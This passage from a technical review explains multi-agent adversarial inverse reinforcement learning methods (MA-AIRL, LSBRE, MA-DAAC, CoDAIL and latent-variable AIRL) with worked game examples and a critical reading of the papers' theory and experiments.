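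Saving the discriminators earlier, while their outputs still vary, does not help. A discriminator measures how much more often a pair occurs in the recordings than in the learners' current play, so its output depends on the learners' mistakes as much as on the experts' goals. For example, the runner that faced a clumsy blocker got a reward of $-\log(0.75)\approx 0.29$ on the landmark, less than half of the 0.69 it got in states it visited as often as the real runner did, although the landmark is the one place the real runner wants to be. Once the blocker improves, the reward there returns to 0.69, even though the runner's goal has not changed. For a reward to remain after training, the discriminator needs a component that still differs between good and bad actions when its output no longer does, as $f$ does in AIRL.

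## Building a reward function into each discriminator

Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL), Yu and colleagues' method, gives each agent an AIRL-style discriminator. Each discriminator contains a function $f_i$ that can still hold information when the discriminator's output has settled at 0.5. The change to the code is small, and most of the paper justifies it. Maximum likelihood requires a formula for the probability of the recorded behaviour under given rewards, and Yu and colleagues first had to find one for several agents.

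### Why Nash equilibrium does not supply a likelihood

An agent in a Nash equilibrium may randomise only among actions that are equally good for it, so every worse action has probability zero. Suppose the runner turns away from the landmark for no reason in one step of a 10,000-step recording. Under any reward that makes this step even slightly worse than the alternative, the whole recording has probability zero. Maximum likelihood then cannot distinguish a reward that explains the other 9,999 steps from one that explains none. Yu and colleagues raise the same objection to correlated equilibrium, a looser concept in which a common signal may link the agents' actions.

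For a single agent, the maximum entropy model avoids this problem by making worse trajectories unlikely instead of impossible. Game theory has a counterpart, the quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In it, each player's mixed strategy is a noisy response to the other players' mixed strategies, as the review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. The logistic version, logistic quantal response equilibrium (LQRE), requires

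$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i(s,a_i')\big)}$$

for every agent, where $Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the agent's expected return from the action, averaged over what the others do. The number $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the multipliers in the derivation of MAGAIL, is the level of rationality. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a best response. (The definition that Yu and colleagues print leaves the others' actions inside the return without averaging over them, so the two sides of their equation do not match.)

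The policies appear on both sides of this equation because $Q_i$ depends on how the others play. In the corridor game, two people each earn 1 for passing and 0 for a collision. If each keeps left with probability $p$, LQRE requires $p = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda(2p-1)})$. At $\lambda = 1$ the only solution is $p = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 3$ the solutions are 0.5, roughly 0.93 and roughly 0.07, and the reward alone does not determine which one a given pair of people uses. Yu and colleagues object that such concepts define the joint policy only implicitly, through a set of constraints. We therefore cannot write the likelihood of a recording as a function of the rewards.

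### LSBRE: taking turns at noisy best responses

Yu and colleagues replace the constraints with a procedure. In a game with a single move, give every agent a provisional action. Then let the agents take turns. On its turn, an agent looks at the others' provisional actions and redraws its own from

$$P_i(a_i\mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda\,r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)}.$$

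Here each agent responds to the actions the others have actually chosen, rather than to their average behaviour as in LQRE. As the agents take turns responding, their joint actions form a Markov chain. Because every action always has a nonzero probability, the chain can get from any joint action to any other, and its long-run frequencies do not depend on where it started. These frequencies form the chain's stationary distribution, which is called the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE).

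The calculations for the corridor here and for matching pennies below are not from Yu and colleagues, who give no worked example. With $\lambda = 1$, a person who sees the other on the left picks left with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. In the long run, both are on the left with probability 0.366 and both are on the right with probability 0.366, so they pass each other 73 per cent of the time. Each of the two kinds of collision has probability 0.134.

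No product policy reproduces this distribution. If the two people choose independently and "both left" is as likely as "both right", their probabilities of keeping left must sum to one, so each of these outcomes has a probability of at most 0.25. LSBRE thus describes people whose choices are linked at the same moment, through a signal or because one has seen what the other is about to do. Yu and colleagues allow for this by saying that some policies may need coordination signals. The runner and the blocker in Keep-Away have no such signal, since each draws its action without seeing the other's.

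LSBRE is unique where Nash equilibrium and LQRE may not be, but the uniqueness comes from averaging over conventions. At $\lambda = 5$, the LSBRE of the corridor assigns probability 0.497 to each convention. A pair that has settled on the left would take about 150 turns, on average, before either person deviated. The behavior of real people who always keep left therefore differs greatly from the stationary distribution, even though they respond to each other as the model assumes.

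Game theorists had already studied this process. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, credit it to Blume and propose its stationary distribution as a solution concept, partly because it always exists and is unique. They also prove that in two-player coordination games the process's settling time grows exponentially with the level of rationality, which explains the 150 turns. *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012) calls the same distribution the logit equilibrium. Yu and colleagues present LSBRE as new and do not cite this work. Their addition is to extend the concept from single moves to Markov games.

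The extension works backwards from the last time step, $T$. In each state at step $T$, the agents play a single-move game with rewards $r_i$, and having them take turns gives the game's LSBRE. This determines the state's value to each agent. At step $T-1$ the agents play another single-move game, but $r_i$ is replaced by the current reward plus the expected value of the next state, including a bonus for the agent's entropy there. Repeating this back to the first step produces a joint policy for each time step.

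From this point Yu and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling $\lambda$, so we cannot tell from recordings whether an agent cares a lot about its rewards or makes few mistakes. The scale of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary.

### Pseudolikelihood in place of the joint likelihood

Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood means adjusting them until the LSBRE makes the recorded joint actions as probable as possible. But the stationary distribution usually has no formula, so each adjustment would require solving a chain over all joint actions, in every state and at every time step. With three agents and five actions each, that chain covers 125 joint actions.

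Yu and colleagues avoid this with the pseudolikelihood, a device that the statistician Julian Besag introduced in 1975. It replaces the probability of the joint action with the product of each agent's probability given the others' actions:

$$\log \pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\;\;\text{becomes}\;\;\sum_i \log \pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s).$$

Each factor is a logistic formula that sums over only one agent's actions. In the corridor, the probability of "both left" is 0.366, while the pseudolikelihood is $0.731 \times 0.731 = 0.534$. The two values differ, but the same reward maximises both. If both people have the same reward for passing, the maximising reward is the logarithm of the ratio of passes to collisions. A theorem in the paper generalises this result: as the number of recordings grows, the pseudolikelihood equations have a solution that approaches the maximum of the joint likelihood.

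The proof of that theorem assumes that the logistic formulas under the true rewards give each expert's actual action probabilities, conditional on the other experts' actions. This is correct if a single joint distribution satisfies all the formulas at once, in which case statisticians call the conditional probabilities compatible. Games often violate this condition. Agents with the same reward, as in the corridor, always have compatible conditionals, but agents whose interests conflict may not.

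### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher earns 1 if the coins are the same, and the opponent earns 1 if they differ. At $\lambda = 1$, the coins are the same 73 per cent of the time after the matcher's turn and 27 per cent of the time after the opponent's. No joint distribution can satisfy both, so the long-run result depends on the order of play. The table gives the LSBRE for three orders of play, read after a full round where the order is fixed, and the rewards that pseudolikelihood infers from unlimited recordings. The true value is 1 in both right-hand columns.

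| Order of turns | How often the coins match | Inferred reward of the matcher for matching | Inferred reward of the opponent for not matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Matcher first | 27% | −1 | 1 |
| Opponent first | 73% | 1 | −1 |

If the players move in a random order, all four combinations of coins are equally likely. Each player's coin is then independent of the other's, so pseudolikelihood estimation produces rewards under which neither player cares about the result. If the order is fixed, the player who moves last makes the final adjustment, and that player's reward is estimated correctly. The first player's estimated reward has the right size but the wrong sign, because in the recordings that player mostly ends up with the outcome it was trying to avoid.

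The paper updates the agents in a fixed sequence in its definition for single moves, but appears to pick the agent to update at random in its definition for Markov games. Update order is a familiar problem in medical statistics, where researchers fill gaps in a dataset by redrawing one variable at a time. *Joint modelling rationale for chained equations* reports that when the conditionals are incompatible, the distribution of the filled-in values can depend on the order of the updates.

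Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditionals can be incompatible. The turn-taking process is then a "pseudo Gibbs sampler", and they cite research showing that it works well when the conditionals have been learned from a large dataset, because its stationary distribution then has conditionals close to the learned ones. This is a good answer for conditionals estimated from samples of one joint distribution, since such estimates are already nearly compatible. It does not help with matching pennies, where the players' rewards fix the conditionals and more data cannot change them.

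The objection matters less for the paper's experiments than for its theory, because the experts in those experiments were not LSBRE players. Yu and colleagues trained them on the true rewards with Song and colleagues' multi-agent optimiser, which gives each agent its own policy, so the experts chose their actions independently given the state, without adjusting to one another within a time step. The matching pennies example therefore gives no reason to expect the method to fail on these recordings, though success on them is not evidence for LSBRE.

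### The discriminator and the training loop

Even the pseudolikelihood is hard to optimise directly, since each conditional depends on expected future rewards. Yu and colleagues move to an approximation of it whose gradient has a familiar form. For each agent, raise the reward on the recorded trajectories and lower the logarithm of a partition function $Z_i$, which sums over all trajectories with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. As in single-agent AIRL, the learned policies supply the samples for estimating $Z_i$, and a classifier carries out the estimate:

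$$D_i(s,\mathbf a) = \frac{\exp f_i(s,\mathbf a)}{\exp f_i(s,\mathbf a) + q_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

The discriminators maximise the same sum of log-probabilities as in MAGAIL, and each policy trains on

$$\log D_i - \log(1-D_i) = f_i(s,\mathbf a) - \log q_i(a_i\mid s).$$

The theory concerns an agent's action probabilities given the others' actions, but the formula uses $q_i(a_i\mid s)$, which comes from a policy that does not depend on those actions. The learned joint policy is therefore always a product policy, in which the agents choose their actions independently given the state. They can coordinate only through what they observe in the state, although the 2021 review says LSBRE lets the method "effectively coordinate multi-agent decisions".

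Suppose that in some state the recorded runner passes the blocker on the left 80 per cent of the time and on the right 20 per cent, and that $f$ has already reached $\log 0.8$ for left and $\log 0.2$ for right. If the learned runner still picks each side half the time, then for left

$$D = \frac{0.8}{0.8+0.5} = 0.615,$$

and the policy's reward is $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. For right, $D$ is 0.286 and the reward is −0.92. Training therefore shifts the policy towards the left. Once it goes left 80 per cent of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both actions and both rewards are zero, so the policy stops changing. The function $f$ still equals $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for left and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for right. In MAGAIL nothing comparable would remain.

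As in single-agent AIRL, Yu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward estimate and a shaping term:

$$f_i(s,a_i,s') = g_i(s,a_i) + \gamma\,h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

Shaping leaves an LSBRE unchanged, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the logistic formula depends only on differences between the actions' values. Yu and colleagues support this with an inequality that omits the agents' entropy and is false without it. For example, an LSBRE player in the corridor matches the other person 73 per cent of the time, and could earn more by always matching. The split requires data on the next state. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a single-agent variant, uses the AIRL discriminator without the split, on the grounds that many offline or partially observable problems do not provide the true next state.

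Algorithm 1 in the paper runs the same loop as MAGAIL, except that the discriminator step updates $g_i$ and $h_i$, and the policies train on either $g_i$ alone or $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$. After training converges, it returns the rewards $g_i$ along with the policies.

The two options for the policies' reward lead to different policies. Suppose $g$ has reached $\log 0.8$ for left and $\log 0.2$ for right, with $h = 0$. A runner that trains on $g$ alone gets more reward the more often it goes left, so it moves towards always going left, and the discriminator has to keep correcting it. The second option includes $-\log q_i$, which makes it best to go left 80 per cent of the time. Someone who uses $g_i$ alone should at least add an entropy bonus in the policy optimiser.

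The paper is also unclear about what the discriminator takes as input. Its equations give $f_i$ the joint action, while Algorithm 1 gives $D_i$ only the agent's own action and the next state. The appendix also mistakenly counts the entropy bonus twice in its recursion for the value of a state, but the algorithm does not use that recursion. Yu and colleagues published their code with their version of the test games, so anyone reproducing the results can check which inputs they used.

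### What the reward function contains at the end of training

Yu and colleagues state that at the optimum $f_i$ approximates the expert's advantage function. A short derivation shows what this means in a game. For given policies, the best discriminator on states and joint actions is $\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_q)$, as in GAIL. Setting this equal to the formula for $D_i$ gives

$$f_i(s,\mathbf a) = \log q_i(a_i\mid s) + \log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,\mathbf a)}{\rho_q(s,\mathbf a)}.$$

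The second term is the same for every agent, and it equals the reward on which the policies train, $f_i - \log q_i$. So when discriminators that see the joint action have converged for the current policies, they give the runner and the blocker identical training rewards, no matter how opposed their real interests are. The policies can still imitate well, as with centralised MAGAIL.

If the experts act independently, the occupancy measures factor and the formula becomes

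$$f_i(s,\mathbf a) = \log \pi_{E,i}(a_i\mid s) + \log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s)}{\rho_q(s)} + \sum_{j\ne i}\log\frac{\pi_{E,j}(a_j\mid s)}{q_j(a_j\mid s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the frequency of the state. Agent $i$'s own learned policy has cancelled out, but its partners' policies have not. Suppose the learned blocker makes a certain move half as often as the recorded one. The runner's $f$ for every action that coincides with this move is then too high by $\log 2 = 0.69$, and the error has nothing to do with the runner. A reward that someone saves before all the agents have converged therefore contains traces of the other agents' mistakes.

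At convergence both correction terms are zero, and $f_i = \log \pi_{E,i}(a_i\mid s)$. The single-agent method has the same optimum, but in a game this means that an agent's learned reward does not depend on what the others do. Suppose two people in the corridor each keep left 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Then each person's $f$ is −0.05 for keeping left and −3.0 for keeping right, whichever side the other person is on. The true reward depends only on whether the two choices agree. It is 1 when both keep right, although $f$ is then at its lowest for both, and 0 when one keeps left, the other keeps right and they collide, although $f$ is then at its highest for the person keeping left.

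If the experts in the corridor do play an LSBRE at $\lambda = 1$, they pass 73 per cent of the time. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that AIRL's policy minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learner's state-action frequencies to the expert's. In this game, the product policy that minimises it has both people toss fair coins. The learners then pass only 50 per cent of the time, and $D$ is 0.59 when they pass and 0.35 when they collide, instead of 0.5 in both cases. Substituting these frequencies into the formula for $f_i$ gives −0.31 for passing and −1.31 for colliding. The difference is exactly 1, the true reward. In this example MA-AIRL recovers the reward because its policies cannot imitate the experts. With independent experts the imitation succeeds, and the part of the reward that depends on the other person disappears from $f_i$.

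Splitting the discriminator into $g_i$ and $h_i$ does not guarantee recovery of the true reward. Fu and colleagues assume deterministic transitions in their recovery result for a state-only $g$, but a blocker that randomises makes the transitions random from the runner's point of view, even if the physics is deterministic. Yu and colleagues cite the single-agent result without proving a counterpart for games. They also let $g_i$ depend on the agent's action, so it can still end up as the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is only one of many rewards that fit the same behaviour.

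### Experiments: how well the policies imitate

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MAGAIL on three of the particle games that Song and colleagues had used: Cooperative Navigation, Cooperative Communication and Keep-Away. Both methods learned from 200 episodes of 50 steps. Neither received information on whether the agents were cooperating or competing, and the only regularisation was a penalty on large weights in the reward network. None of the games has more than three agents, and *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* criticises MA-AIRL for being tested with so few agents and for the amount of simulation it needs.

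In Cooperative Navigation, the experts' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MAGAIL and −391.3 for random policies. (Song and colleagues report scores for this game on a different scale, so they can't be compared with these.) MA-AIRL closes more than half of the gap between MAGAIL and the experts, but on a scale from random play at 0 to expert play at 1, the two methods score 0.99 and 0.97. The spread across random seeds is 2.5 for MA-AIRL and 3.0 for MAGAIL, but Yu and colleagues do not give the number of seeds, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 5.3-point difference is. In Cooperative Communication, both methods come close enough to the experts to leave little room for improvement. The experts scored −12.71, MA-AIRL −12.73 and MAGAIL −12.81, with a spread of about 1.6 for each.

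For Keep-Away, Yu and colleagues paired each learned policy with an expert opponent and counted a policy as better if it earned more and its opponent earned less. Unlike Song and colleagues' evaluation, theirs includes a game between two experts, which makes it possible to measure imitation. The runner's return in each pairing was:

| Runner | Blocker | Runner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | −6.80 |
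| MAGAIL | Expert | −6.98 |
| MA-AIRL | Expert | −6.79 |
| Expert | MAGAIL | −6.92 |
| Expert | MA-AIRL | −7.37 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that MA-AIRL consistently performs better and that this suggests superior imitation. The runner's scores support this, although the differences are smaller than the spread of 0.3 across seeds. MA-AIRL's blocker holds the expert runner to −7.37, which is worse than the runner's result against the expert blocker. The paper counts this as better performance, but it is worse imitation, because the result is 0.56 away from the expert's while MAGAIL's is 0.11 away. A user who wants the strongest possible opponent may not mind, but somebody who needs realistic traffic or realistic players should prefer the policy that best reproduces the expert's result.

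### Experiments: how well the rewards match the true ones

The results on rewards are stronger, and they matter more because MA-AIRL is designed to recover rewards. Yu and colleagues compared each learned reward with the one the game's designers wrote, using Pearson correlation to measure how close the relationship is to a straight line and Spearman correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agree. They took $g_i$ as the learned reward for MA-AIRL and the logarithm of the discriminator's output for MAGAIL.

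| Game | Measure | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | Pearson | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| | Spearman | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Cooperative Communication | Pearson | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| | Spearman | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-Away, runner | Pearson | 0.497 | 0.720 |
| | Spearman | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Keep-Away, blocker | Pearson | 0.392 | 0.667 |
| | Spearman | 0.653 | 0.907 |

MA-AIRL does better in every row. In Cooperative Navigation, the improvement in Pearson correlation is about four times the spread between agents, which is 0.08 for MAGAIL and 0.03 for MA-AIRL. Yu and colleagues also tracked this correlation during training and found that MAGAIL's began high and then fell dramatically, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This is the best evidence in the paper for the theory of the discriminator, because the fall is what one would expect if the output of MAGAIL's discriminator drifts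 towards 0.5 as the policies improve. Because of the fall, the size of MA-AIRL's lead depends on when training stops.

All agents in the two cooperative games have the same true reward. Yu and colleagues report that the separately learned rewards are highly correlated with one another, and they take this as a sign that the method can discover a common interest. Some agreement is unavoidable, because two rewards that each have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the true reward must have a correlation of at least about 0.55 with each other on the same data. But when the discriminators take the joint action as input, every $f_i$ also contains the same occupancy ratio until training converges, so some agreement could appear even between agents that share no goal.

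The learned rewards are less accurate in Keep-Away. Averaged over the two agents, the Pearson correlation is 0.694 for MA-AIRL and 0.445 for MAGAIL. At a correlation of 0.694, a straight-line fit to the learned reward would account for about half of the variation in the true one (0.694² ≈ 0.48). MA-AIRL's weakest result is the runner's Spearman correlation of 0.534. The runner's Pearson correlation is higher, at 0.720, which could mean that the learned reward separates very good situations from very bad ones but often misorders the ordinary ones in between. A new policy would mostly have to choose between ordinary situations. Yu and colleagues report no spread for Keep-Away, so it is unclear whether another run would give similar numbers.

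The description of the measurement is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues write in one place that they compare rewards for the same state-action pairs, and in another that they compare returns for each trajectory. If they used returns, the test could hardly detect potential shaping, because shaping terms almost cancel along a trajectory, and a badly shaped $g_i$ could still have a correlation close to 1.

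Under either reading, the correlation covers only situations that occur in the data. A learned reward could agree perfectly with the true one in every state the agents visited and still be highest in a state they never visited. A new policy trained on that reward would try to reach that state. Yu and colleagues did not train new policies on their frozen rewards, so their experiments would not reveal such an error.

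Correlation also doesn't show whether a reward depends on the other agents in the right way. For the two people who each keep left 95 per cent of the time, each person's learned reward at convergence is the logarithm of their own policy, which does not depend on what the other person does. On recordings of their own behaviour, this reward still has a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with the true reward for passing, close to MA-AIRL's average in Keep-Away. This is because the other person is nearly always on the left, so keeping left and passing nearly always coincide. If a newcomer who keeps right replaces one of the two, the same reward trains the other to walk straight into the newcomer.

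## Extending the methods to many agents and to coordinated actions

Song and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested their methods on particle games with at most four agents, but a recording of a motorway can have a hundred. The simulator may also be slow, and the recorded people may want different things or coordinate in ways that the state does not explain. Researchers have changed the methods to deal with each of these difficulties, but most of the changes improve only the policies and do not produce a reusable reward.

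### Too many interactions with the environment

MACK, the optimiser behind both methods, learns on-policy. It uses each batch of simulated steps for one update and then discards it, because the policy that produced the batch has changed. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues replaced MACK with an off-policy optimiser, which stores old steps in a buffer and learns from them many times. They kept MA-AIRL's discriminator and called the result MA-DAAC, for multi-agent discriminator-actor-attention-critic.

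Old steps remain useful because the critic estimates $Q_i(s,\mathbf a)$, the return that agent $i$ can expect after a particular joint action. It can learn this from any stored step, whichever policy chose the action. The advantage that trains the policy is then

$$A_i(s,\mathbf a) = Q_i(s,\mathbf a) - \sum_{a_i'} q_i(a_i'\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i',a_{-i}),$$

which compares the agent's action with its own alternatives while the others' actions stay fixed.

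MACK also gives every agent a separate critic that takes all agents' data as input. Each of the $N$ critics has an input whose size is proportional to $N$, so the total number of parameters grows roughly with the square of $N$. (Jeon and colleagues call this growth exponential.) MA-DAAC's agents share most of one critic, which summarises the other agents as a weighted sum with learned weights. Mean field methods simplify further by replacing the other agents with their average, but this works only if the agents are interchangeable.

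The main test was Rover Tower, a game that pairs moving rovers with stationary towers. Each tower knows its rover's destination and can only send it messages. Jeon and colleagues ran the game with 8, 12 and 16 agents, gave each method 100,000 episodes of 25 steps, and averaged ten runs. They then froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them in the same game. The table shows the scores for 16 agents with one discriminator each. The experts scored 123.9 and random policies −7.0.

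| Method | Imitation, 50 demonstrations | Imitation, 200 demonstrations | New policies, 50 demonstrations | New policies, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAIL | 41.0 | 104.9 | 21.0 | 58.0 |
| MA-AIRL | 47.5 | 108.5 | 53.8 | 84.5 |
| MA-DAAC | 82.2 | 113.1 | 77.3 | 106.9 |

With 50 demonstrations, MA-DAAC covers 68 per cent of the distance from random to expert play, compared with 42 per cent for MA-AIRL and 37 per cent for MAGAIL. With 200 demonstrations, the confidence intervals for imitation performance overlap, and with only eight agents all three methods match the experts. The paper's claim that MA-DAAC needs far fewer interactions is based on learning curves that rise earlier. The paper doesn't give the size of the reduction, so users cannot tell how much simulation they would save. The comparison also changes the optimiser, the critic and the discriminator's data at once,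 so it does not show which change matters most.

The gap between the methods is wider for the learned rewards. New policies trained with MAGAIL's discriminators as rewards still get about halfway from random to expert play. A fully converged discriminator could not produce this improvement, but imitation is imperfect with 16 agents, so the discriminators' outputs still vary.

MA-DAAC's rewards may also benefit from a shortcut. Its discriminators train on the buffer without any correction for old data, and the buffer holds 1.25 million steps, half of a Rover Tower run. The best discriminator then compares the experts with a mixture of past learners, so that

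$$f_i(s,\mathbf a) = \log q_i(a_i\mid s) + \log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,\mathbf a)}{\rho_B(s,\mathbf a)},$$

where $\rho_B$ is the distribution of the data in the buffer. Even when the current policies match the experts, the last term still favours situations that the experts reached more often than earlier, clumsier learners did. New policies also start out clumsy, so this term could help to guide them. Jeon and colleagues offer a different explanation, that MA-AIRL's rewards easily overfit to the latest batch.

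A policy's success at imitating the experts was poor evidence that the learned reward was good. In Cooperative Navigation with 200 demonstrations, MA-AIRL with centralised discriminators produced policies that scored −78.4, almost the same as the experts' −77.1. New policies trained on the rewards from those runs scored −208.9, worse than random play at −178.6. When each agent had its own discriminator, new policies trained on the learned rewards scored −70.6, better than the experts.

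Correlation with the true reward was no better a guide. Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the correlations that Yu and colleagues reported, perhaps because the implementations differ, and they found that policies trained on rewards with a low correlation could still be expert-like. Anyone who wants to reuse a learned reward should therefore test it first by training new policies on it.

Fu and colleagues recommended rewards that depend only on the state, but these can fail when each agent sees only part of it. In Cooperative Communication, for example, the speaker observes the target's colour, which stays the same for the whole episode, and the speaker's message appears only in the listener's observation. A discriminator that receives only the speaker's observations therefore cannot distinguish a correct message from a wrong one. Centralised discriminators receive both agents' observations,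 but they failed with many agents. In Rover Tower with 16 agents and 200 demonstrations, none of the three methods scored above 10 when using centralised discriminators.

### Actions coordinated within a time step

Suppose the recorded pair in the corridor always pass each other, half the time on the left and half on the right, and nothing in the state shows which side they will use. As before, independent policies would collide half the time. In *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tried to capture such links between agents' actions with CoDAIL (decentralised adversarial imitation learning with correlated policies), which gives each agent a model of the others.

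Each agent has a model $\sigma_i(a_{-i}\mid s)$ that predicts what the others are about to do, which it learns by supervised learning from their behaviour. At every step the agent draws a guess $\hat a_{-i}$ from this model and then chooses its own action from $q_i(a_i\mid s,\hat a_{-i})$. The discriminator takes the joint action as input, and the objective for agent $i$ is

$$\min_{q_i}\max_{D_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\alpha\log(1-D_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}))\big] - \lambda H(q_i).$$

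The weight $\alpha$ is how often a situation would occur if agent $i$ played with the experts, divided by how often it occurs with the learned partners. For the good runner with the clumsy blocker, $\alpha$ would be one third on the landmark, so the runner would no longer lose reward for the blocker's mistakes. But $\alpha$ is hard to estimate and may vary wildly, so Liu and colleagues set it to 1, which means the runner loses that reward again. They report that setting $\alpha$ to 1 made no significant difference to performance.

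Guessing the other person's action also does not coordinate the actions the two people actually take. In the corridor, suppose each model predicts left and right equally often, and each policy chooses the side predicted for the other person. The discriminator trains on pairs of an agent's action and its guess, which always match, just as the two people's actions do in the recordings. It therefore outputs 0.5, and the policies stop changing. When the two people actually walk, they draw their guesses separately, so the guesses agree only half the time and the collisions continue. In a longer game, the collision would appear in the next state, where the discriminators could penalise it.

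The guess does make each agent's behaviour more flexible, because the agent can mix several responses in the same state. Liu and colleagues tested the method with 200 demonstrations of each of four particle games. They measured the difference between the learners' and the demonstrators' rewards, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of their positions. Lower values are better for both measures. The table includes a variant whose discriminators take the joint action as input but whose policies do not use a guess about the other agents.

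| Method | Keep-Away, reward gap | Keep-Away, divergence | Predator-Prey, reward gap | Predator-Prey, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDAIL | 0.27 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Joint-action discriminators only | 1.81 | 46.6 | 27.6 | 16.7 |
| MAGAIL | 1.96 | 51.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| MA-AIRL | 12.27 | 69.1 | 279.5 | 71.6 |
| Random policies | 28.27 | 191.3 | 100.7 | 37.6 |

Joint-action discriminators alone bring little or no improvement over MAGAIL, so the gain comes from the policies. The size of that gain may differ on other data, because the demonstrators were trained with the same kind of opponent model. The divergences also come from a single random seed.

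MA-AIRL's results conflict with earlier ones. It does worse than random play in Predator-Prey and much worse than MAGAIL in Keep-Away. Yu and colleagues had found MA-AIRL slightly better than MAGAIL in Keep-Away, and Jeon and colleagues found the two about equal. The ranking evidently depends on the implementation, since the method is the same and the game is nominally the same.

In Cooperative Communication, CoDAIL and MAGAIL have almost identical reward gaps (0.632 and 0.638) but very different divergences (6.4 and 34.7). Two sets of policies can earn the same reward but produce quite different movements, so checking whether behaviour is realistic requires measuring the behaviour directly.

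Liu and colleagues also prove that the demonstrators' play is an approximate Nash equilibrium under the recovered reward. No agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone, where $\varepsilon$ is $\lambda$ times the largest difference in entropy between the demonstrator's policy and an alternative. With five actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, this difference can be as large as $\log 5/(1-\gamma)\approx 161$, so the bound is useful only if $\lambda$ is very small or if, as Liu and colleagues propose, very random policies are excluded. The bound does not apply to the learned policies.

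### Agents with different aims in one dataset

A motorway recording includes both drivers who are about to exit and drivers who are staying on. Each car appears too briefly to provide enough data for learning its own reward, but a single reward for all drivers would not distinguish the two aims. *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song et al., 2020) uses one reward function, $r(s,a_i\mid z_i)$, where $z_i$ is a latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that represents whatever distinguishes driver $i$ from the others. Because the reward depends on $z_i$, a distribution over $z$ gives a distribution over rewards.

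The model gives a recorded trajectory $\tau_i$ the log-likelihood

$$\log\int p(z)\,\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_{i,t}\mid z)\big)}{Z(r,z)}\,dz,$$

where $p(z)$ is a normal distribution. The integral inside the logarithm is hard to optimise. Gruver and colleagues therefore add an inference network that estimates $z$ from a recorded trajectory, and maximise a lower bound on the likelihood. Once $z$ is given, the part of the bound that contains the reward is an ordinary AIRL problem in which the reward and the policy both take $z$ as an extra input. A further term asks the policy to reproduce each recorded trajectory from its inferred $z$, so that $z$ does not become irrelevant. (The printed loss for the inference network has the wrong sign. Minimising it as written would push the inferred values away from $p(z)$.)

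The test data were car trajectories from German motorways and aircraft trajectories near airports. With the latent variable $z$, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions fell from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft. The distance at the end of the trajectory fell by less than 3 per cent in both cases. The paper reports no spread across runs and compares the method only with a version without $z$. It also doesn't specify whether $z$ was inferred from the same trajectory that the policy then had to reproduce. If it was, $z$ would have given the policy information about where to go.

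Without true rewards for comparison, Gruver and colleagues could only plot the learned rewards and examine the resulting policies. In one plot, the reward plausibly reflects a lane change, but the reconstruction term also encourages $z$ to store the path that a car took. A reward for following that path would pass the same checks but be useless on another road.

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method, Burn-InfoGAIL. It also uses a latent variable to separate driving styles, but it builds on GAIL and so learns policies without recovering a reward function.

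### Many similar drivers

Testing a self-driving car in simulation requires dozens of realistic vehicles around it, and having many of them matters more than capturing the differences between their drivers. One approach is to train a single simulated driver with GAIL while all other cars replay their recorded paths, and then put copies of that driver in every car. However, the copies then face neighbours that behave differently from the recorded ones, and one car's small error can disrupt the cars around it.

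In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) instead train the copies together. Their method, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), has one policy for all cars and one critic that scores them all. Cars still act differently because each has its own observations. The method assumes that all drivers have the same observation space, action space and reward function, and that a driver's reward depends on the state and its own action but not directly on the others' actions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic violates all these assumptions to some degree.

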